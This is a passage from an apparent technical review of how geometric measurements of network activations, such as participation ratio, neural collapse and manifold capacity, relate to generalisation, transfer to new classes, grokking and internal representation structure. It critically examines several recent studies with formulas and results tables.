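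Whether equivariant image networks outperform ordinary networks trained with data augmentation seems to depend on the task. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) cites two earlier studies with different results. Quiroga and colleagues found no advantage for equivariant convolutional networks in classifying images. Gerken and colleagues found a large advantage in segmentation on a sphere, where the network has to label each part of the image. Larger models and more data helped the networks trained with augmentation but did not close the gap. The results may differ partly because a classifier can give the right label without tracking where anything is, whereas a segmentation has to rotate with the image.

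## Predicting generalisation from geometric measurements

Researchers can measure a network's equivariance only for a symmetry they already know. Other measurements don't require a known symmetry, because they describe the size and shape of the clouds that activations form. Several studies have examined whether these measurements predict a network's accuracy, both on new images of familiar classes and on classes it has never seen.

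### Four measurements

Most of these studies examine the penultimate layer, the last one before the output, because an image classifier separates its classes there with flat boundaries. Researchers call the cloud of activations for all inputs of one class an object manifold, although it need not be smooth.

Besides the intrinsic dimension of such a cloud, researchers often measure its participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the cloud fills. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th principal component, it equals

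$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio is 4 for four equal variances and about 1.2 for variances of 9 and 1. It can exceed the intrinsic dimension when the cloud of points curves, as the ring of months does.

In 2020, Papyan and colleagues described neural collapse, which happens late in the training of classifiers. The activations of each class shrink towards their average, and the averages spread out evenly. Three classes end up at the corners of an equilateral triangle and four at the corners of a tetrahedron. A common score for the shrinking is

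$$\mathrm{NC1}=\frac1P\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $P$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes and $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance between their averages. The dagger marks an inverse that ignores directions in which the averages barely differ. A smaller score means stronger collapse.

Manifold capacity measures how easily flat boundaries separate the classes. If the activations are projected onto a random subspace, classes that form small clouds far apart will usually remain separable, even when the subspace has far fewer dimensions than the original space. The critical dimension, $N_{\text{crit}}$, is the smallest number of dimensions at which the classes remain separable at least half the time. For $P$ classes, the capacity is $P/N_{\text{crit}}$.

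*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) used capacity to measure how much training reorganises a network's features. Test accuracy can't show this, because it also rises in networks whose features hardly change. The researchers varied how fast the hidden layers learned relative to the output layer. Capacity tracked this setting better than conventional measures, such as how far the weights had moved.

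### The terms of the capacity formula

A later study, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, breaks the critical dimension into parts:

$$N_{\text{crit}}=\frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})}.$$

- $P$ is the number of classes.
- $D$, the effective dimension, estimates how many directions the activations vary in within a class. It gives more weight to the points that limit where a boundary can go.
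- $R$, the effective radius, is the size of that variation relative to the distance of the class's centre from the origin.
- $\Psi$, the effective utility, lies between 0 and 1. It is the share of $N_{\text{crit}}$ that variation within classes accounts for.

With $P=2$, $D=10$, $R=1$ and $\Psi=0.5$, the formula gives $20/(0.5\times2)=20$ dimensions. Changing the other terms gives:

| Change | $D$ | $R$ | $\Psi$ | $N_{\text{crit}}$ |
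|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 20 |
| $D$ halved | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| $R$ halved | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 |
| $D$ and $\Psi$ both halved | 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 20 |

In the last row, the classes have become more compact but are no easier to separate. Chou and colleagues interpret a low $\Psi$ as this kind of inefficient compression. If every class shrinks to a point, $\Psi$ approaches zero. The formula follows from how the terms are defined, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and does not predict what training will do. In a real network, the terms usually change together.

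### Low dimension and familiar classes

In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension rises and then falls across the layers of image classifiers. Networks with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer tended to be more accurate on test images.

*Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) offers a theoretical reason by proving an upper bound on the generalisation error. The bound depends on the intrinsic dimension of the activations and on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the maximum change in its output per unit change in its input. A sample of fixed size covers a low-dimensional distribution more densely, so the training data approximate the whole distribution better. The law that Perera and colleagues derived for diffusion models relies on a similar effect. But the bound only limits how large the error can be,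 so the lower-dimensional of two networks won't necessarily be more accurate.

Early evidence on new classes conflicted. Galanti and colleagues showed in 2022 that neural collapse can extend to new classes if the training data contain enough classes with many examples each. Zhu and colleagues found in 2023 that encouraging more varied, less correlated features improved out-of-distribution performance.

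### Networks that differ on new classes

Chou and colleagues trained several kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. For each pairing of an architecture with one of two optimisers, they ran every combination of four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds, giving 48 runs per pairing. All the networks classified over 99 per cent of the training images correctly and between 88 and 95 per cent of the test images.

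They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its penultimate activations, using images from CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes do not overlap with the original ten. Some networks with nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed greatly on the new classes. Effective dimension, effective utility and the participation ratio, all measured on CIFAR-10 alone, predicted these differences well, with lower values indicating worse results.

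Test accuracy on CIFAR-10, simple statistics such as how many activations were zero, and measures of the network's confidence were weak and inconsistent predictors. Neural collapse was less consistent than the best geometric measures. Numerical rank, which counts the directions with non-negligible variance, did well in most settings but failed in a few. The geometric measures also worked for different network sizes and for new classes from ImageNet.

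These correlations come from networks trained with different learning rates and weight decay, and Chou and colleagues do not report them with those settings held fixed. Strong weight decay, for example, might compress the classes and separately harm transfer. In that case the measures would still be useful for choosing a network, but changing the geometry might not improve transfer.

### Choosing between two sets of weights

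A more practical test used 20 architectures from the PyTorch library, each available with an older and a newer set of weights trained on ImageNet. The newer weights always have higher ImageNet accuracy. Chou and colleagues predicted that the set with both higher effective dimension and higher effective utility would do better on nine other image datasets. They made no prediction if the differences were within measurement error or had opposite signs.

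One of the architectures, RegNet X 1.6GF, shows the pattern they were looking for:

| | Older weights | Newer weights |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 11.35 | 9.19 |
| Effective utility | 0.935 | 0.908 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| Accuracy on pets | 91.9% | 92.4% |
| Accuracy on flowers | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Accuracy on cars | 54.0% | 40.5% |
| Accuracy on aircraft | 40.4% | 23.0% |

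The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 per cent. Choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37 per cent of the time. (The text of the paper describes predictions for 15 architectures, but its table lists 14, which matches the total of 126.)

A fairer baseline is a rule that always selects the older weights. From the published table, this rule would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67 per cent. The geometric rule was right in seven more, because of the one architecture for which it selected the newer weights. It was also useful that the geometric rule gave no prediction for six architectures. The 37 per cent figure corresponds to 67 of all 180 comparisons, which implies that neither set of weights had a clear advantage in those six.

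The evidence is also less varied than the total suggests, because eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets. For the three vision transformers, the rule was right in only 12 of 27 comparisons. Other geometric measures, alone or in pairs, were right 62 to 76 per cent of the time, so the result doesn't single out effective dimension and utility. When Chou and colleagues retrained whole networks, rather than only a new classifier, on flowers or cars, the two sets of weights reached similar accuracy, although networks starting from the older weights sometimes learned faster at first.

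### Fifty-two pretrained classifiers

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 families. More accurate models had a higher effective dimension in the last layer. Effective dimension here means the participation ratio of the activations for all classes together, which differs from $D$ in the capacity formula. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.50, or 0.67 after controlling for the number of parameters. With activations from CIFAR-10 images, the correlation after the same control was 0.75.

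More accurate models also compressed more from the first layer to the last, with a correlation of −0.65. Since their last layers had more effective dimensions, their first layers must have had many more to produce this stronger compression.

Controlling only for the number of parameters is not enough. Depth alone had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, and the width of the last layer limits how many directions its activations can vary in. The training recipe matters too, since the two sets of PyTorch weights for the same architecture differ in both accuracy and geometry. Models from the same family are also too similar to count as independent evidence.

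Yadav claims that the relationship is causal, based on two interventions in networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the first, adding noise to the penultimate activations raised their effective dimension and lowered accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94 between the changes. But noise also destroys information about the image, which would lower accuracy even if the dimension stayed the same. The effect also varied greatly between networks. In ResNet-18, the effective dimension rose from 9.8 to about 229 while accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points. In DenseNet-121, it rose by 666 and accuracy fell by 76 points.

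The other intervention removed all but the largest principal components. This lowered the effective dimension slightly and left accuracy almost unchanged, so the discarded directions were unnecessary. ResNet-18 lost 0.05 points of accuracy with nine components and 3 points with eight. This is expected under neural collapse, because ten evenly spread class averages span nine dimensions. Neither intervention shows that the effective dimension itself affects accuracy. Showing that would require changing the geometry without adding or removing information about the classes.

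### Why compression can help or hurt

Some of these results conflict only because they come from measuring different point clouds. Ansuini and colleagues linked accuracy to low dimension, while Yadav linked it to high dimension across all classes. If each of $P$ classes collapsed to a point and the points spread out evenly, the participation ratio of the whole cloud would be $P-1$, which is 999 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and 1 for two classes. A good classifier could therefore have a high participation ratio on ImageNet and a low one on a task with two classes.

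This may explain why Yadav found the opposite correlation, −0.96, among eight text models trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. The most accurate had an effective dimension of 1.27 and the least accurate 4.43. However, the explanation does not fully account for Yadav's two sets of results for three architectures trained on CIFAR-10. Their effective dimension was about 10 at 86 to 88 per cent accuracy but about 4 at 94 to 95 per cent, below the 9 that ideal collapse with ten classes would give.

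The remaining conflict is between familiar and new classes. A network that only has to distinguish cats from trucks can ignore the length of a cat's coat. This makes the cloud of cat representations more compact and doesn't hurt performance on the original task, but it makes Persian and Siamese cats harder to tell apart later. Variation within the old classes can be the information that separates the new ones. This explanation would also fit the finding of Galanti and colleagues, because training on many classes requires a network to preserve more distinctions.

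The RegNet results provide some support for this. The newer weights did better than the older ones on pets in seven of eight cases and worse on aircraft in all eight. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog but only a few kinds of aircraft, so training on it favours keeping the details that distinguish pets.

Compression should do less harm if the classes stay the same. When Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images of the original classes, test accuracy on clean images was usually the best predictor of performance. For new classes, higher effective dimension goes with better transfer only in networks that have already learned their original task. Untrained networks have very high effective dimensions but transfer poorly.

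### Tests on language models

The most comparable test on language models gave a largely negative result. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compared geometric measures with the loss on computer code, used as out-of-distribution text. The effective rank of the last-layer activations had a rank correlation of 0.83 with this loss, so models whose activations spread over more directions tended to do worse.

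Most controls removed the relationship. The correlation fell to 0.002 after a linear adjustment and to 0.12 as a partial correlation, but remained at 0.80 after an adjustment labelled "Hoffmann", probably the scaling law that predicts loss from model size and the amount of training data. Adding effective rank to a predictive model did not improve its predictions, and loss on ordinary text predicted loss on code better than any geometric measure did.

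*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found that Llama models with lower intrinsic dimension in the last layer tended to answer multiple-choice questions more accurately, but called the measure only a "weak proxy" for generalisation. Yadav also examined 15 models that generate text, including GPT-2 and Qwen, but compared their compression with their effective dimension, not their accuracy. Since compression is calculated from effective dimension, a correlation between the two is little evidence about performance.

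None of these studies tests whether effective dimension and utility predict how well a language model will learn unfamiliar categories. Chou and colleagues leave the extension to language for future work.

### Features and readout during training

Geometric measurements can also follow a single network as it learns. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, split each network into an encoder $\phi$, which turns the input into penultimate activations, and a readout $W$, the final layer of weights that turns them into scores:

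$$f(x)=W\phi(x).$$

Poor test accuracy can come from either the encoder or the readout. To tell which was responsible, the researchers trained a new linear probe on the activations at different points in training. If the probe does much better than the network on test data, the encoder has useful features that the readout isn't using well. They also tracked $N_{\text{crit}}$, which falls as the encoder makes the classes easier to separate.

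The tasks were addition modulo 113, permutations of five objects, and finding three relevant digits among 40. Between about 20 and 80 per cent of the total fall in $N_{\text{crit}}$ on training examples came before test accuracy began to rise. This contradicts a strict version of one theory of grokking, in which a network first fits the training data with almost fixed features and begins to learn better ones only when test accuracy rises. On test examples, 5 to 50 per cent of the fall came before the rise, so in some networks nearly all the improvement on unseen inputs came later.

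This fits the frequency-based measurements of Nanda and colleagues, which also showed gradual change before the jump. But researchers can measure $N_{\text{crit}}$ without knowing which frequencies the network uses, or even that the task involves a group.

The researchers also argue that the readout favours the training examples before the jump. As evidence, they measured how well similarities between activations match the labels. The match was better for training examples than for test examples, and this gap mostly disappeared as the networks generalised. The gap was much smaller in comparable networks that did not grok. However, the measure describes the direction in which the readout would learn, not the readout's weights. It depends only on the activations, so the gap could equally mean that the encoder organises training examples first.

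The same measurements suggest that some examples of grokking have a different cause. In the handwritten-digit experiment from *Omnigrok*, the initial weights were more than four times their usual size and the network trained on only 1,000 images. Before test accuracy rose, the probe's accuracy fell and $N_{\text{crit}}$ increased, so training made the features worse. With ordinary initial weights and more data, the delay in test accuracy and both of these changes disappeared.

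Chou and colleagues also studied double descent, where test performance improves, worsens and then improves again during training. They produced it by giving some training images the wrong labels. While test accuracy was falling, the features became less separable and the readout used them poorly. Later, the activations matched the wrong labels better than the correct ones. Without the wrong labels, double descent disappeared.

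None of these measures can detect group structure. In the addition task, $N_{\text{crit}}$ describes 113 clouds, one for each answer. Randomly swapping the labels of whole clouds would leave their dimensions, sizes and separability unchanged, but the cyclic order would be lost. A low $N_{\text{crit}}$ is therefore consistent with both a network that places the answers on circles and one that separates them without any order.

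### A predictor that failed further tests

Earlier research shows how easily such correlations can mislead. *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021) measured the path a network's weights follow during training, rather than the shape of its activations. It proposed that a path with a lower fractal dimension indicates a smaller generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training and test data.

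To estimate this dimension, one joins $n$ points from the path with the shortest possible network of lines. The network's total length grows roughly as $n^{1-1/d}$, so the growth rate gives the dimension $d$. For example, the length barely grows with $n$ when the points lie along a straight line ($d = 1$), and grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$ when they fill a square ($d = 2$).

In *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) repeated later experiments that used this idea, with six learning rates and six batch sizes. They tested a Euclidean version of the measure, which uses the distance between weights, and a loss-based version, which uses the difference in the network's losses on the training data.

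| Correlation with the generalisation gap | Seven-layer network, digits | AlexNet, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean dimension | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Loss-based dimension | 0.88 | −0.31 |
| Learning rate divided by batch size | −0.98 | −0.98 |

A ratio of two training settings, chosen before training, was more closely related to the generalisation gap than either the Euclidean or the loss-based dimension. For most batch sizes, differences in learning rate could explain the correlation between the Euclidean dimension and the gap. The loss-based dimension did better in this test, but on CIFAR-10 its correlation with the gap had the wrong sign.

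Both dimensions also failed when Tan and colleagues changed something other than the learning rate or batch size. When they started networks from weights that lead to poor generalisation, these networks had larger generalisation gaps, but for some architectures and data sets neither dimension was higher. When they varied the width of a network, neither dimension tracked the gap correctly.

These results aren't direct evidence against measurements of activations, but they suggest how to test them. A predictor that works across learning rates and weight decay should also work when those settings are fixed and when something else causes the failure. The comparison of PyTorch weights partly tests this, because the newer training recipes differ in several ways.

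### The same output from different networks

Networks with identical outputs can compute them in very different ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every input, and the same kind of picture can show how each hidden neuron responds.

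The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing which ones to mutate and combine. Kumar and colleagues rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network, with the same layers but random initial weights, to produce the same image.

In the Picbreeder network, mirror symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and separate neurons handled features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained copy showed no clear symmetry until the output. Changing single weights in the Picbreeder network could widen the mouth or make the skull wink, while such changes in the copy produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's structure a fractured entangled representation, meaning that it computes one regularity in several separate pieces and mixes features that should be independent. They call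 the opposite a unified factored representation.

Looking at neurons one at a time can miss a symmetry, because one neuron might respond to the left eye and another to the right, so reflecting the input swaps their activations. Kumar and colleagues partly addressed this by examining principal components and changing many weights at once, and the copy still looked disorganised. A more direct test would fit a map from each pixel's activations to those of the mirror-image pixel, as Lenc and Vedaldi did for whole photographs.

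The experiment shows that correct symmetric output doesn't require symmetric internal structure. It can't show a difference in ordinary generalisation, because both networks give the same output everywhere. Internal structure might matter when a network has to learn something new, but the results of changing weights by hand are only indirect evidence of that. The comparison also uses very small networks, and people had selected the Picbreeder images over many generations.

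For language models, the evidence is only suggestive. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but answered ten for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They take this as a sign that the model added different kinds of object in different ways. They acknowledge that such errors can disappear in larger models, but argue that the fractured structure may remain. If so, researchers would have to examine the models' activations to detect it, because correct answers couldn't rule it out.

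A follow-up paper, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), argues that networks with this structure retain old skills better when they learn new ones, and takes some of its networks from Picbreeder. Another follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), proposes encouraging the structure during ordinary training by also requiring the network to keep its activations easy for an autoencoder to compress. This requirement need not cause the harmful compression found in the CIFAR-10 networks, because activations can follow a few simple rules and still preserve differences within a class. Repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment with this extra training objective would test whether it also helps with new classes.
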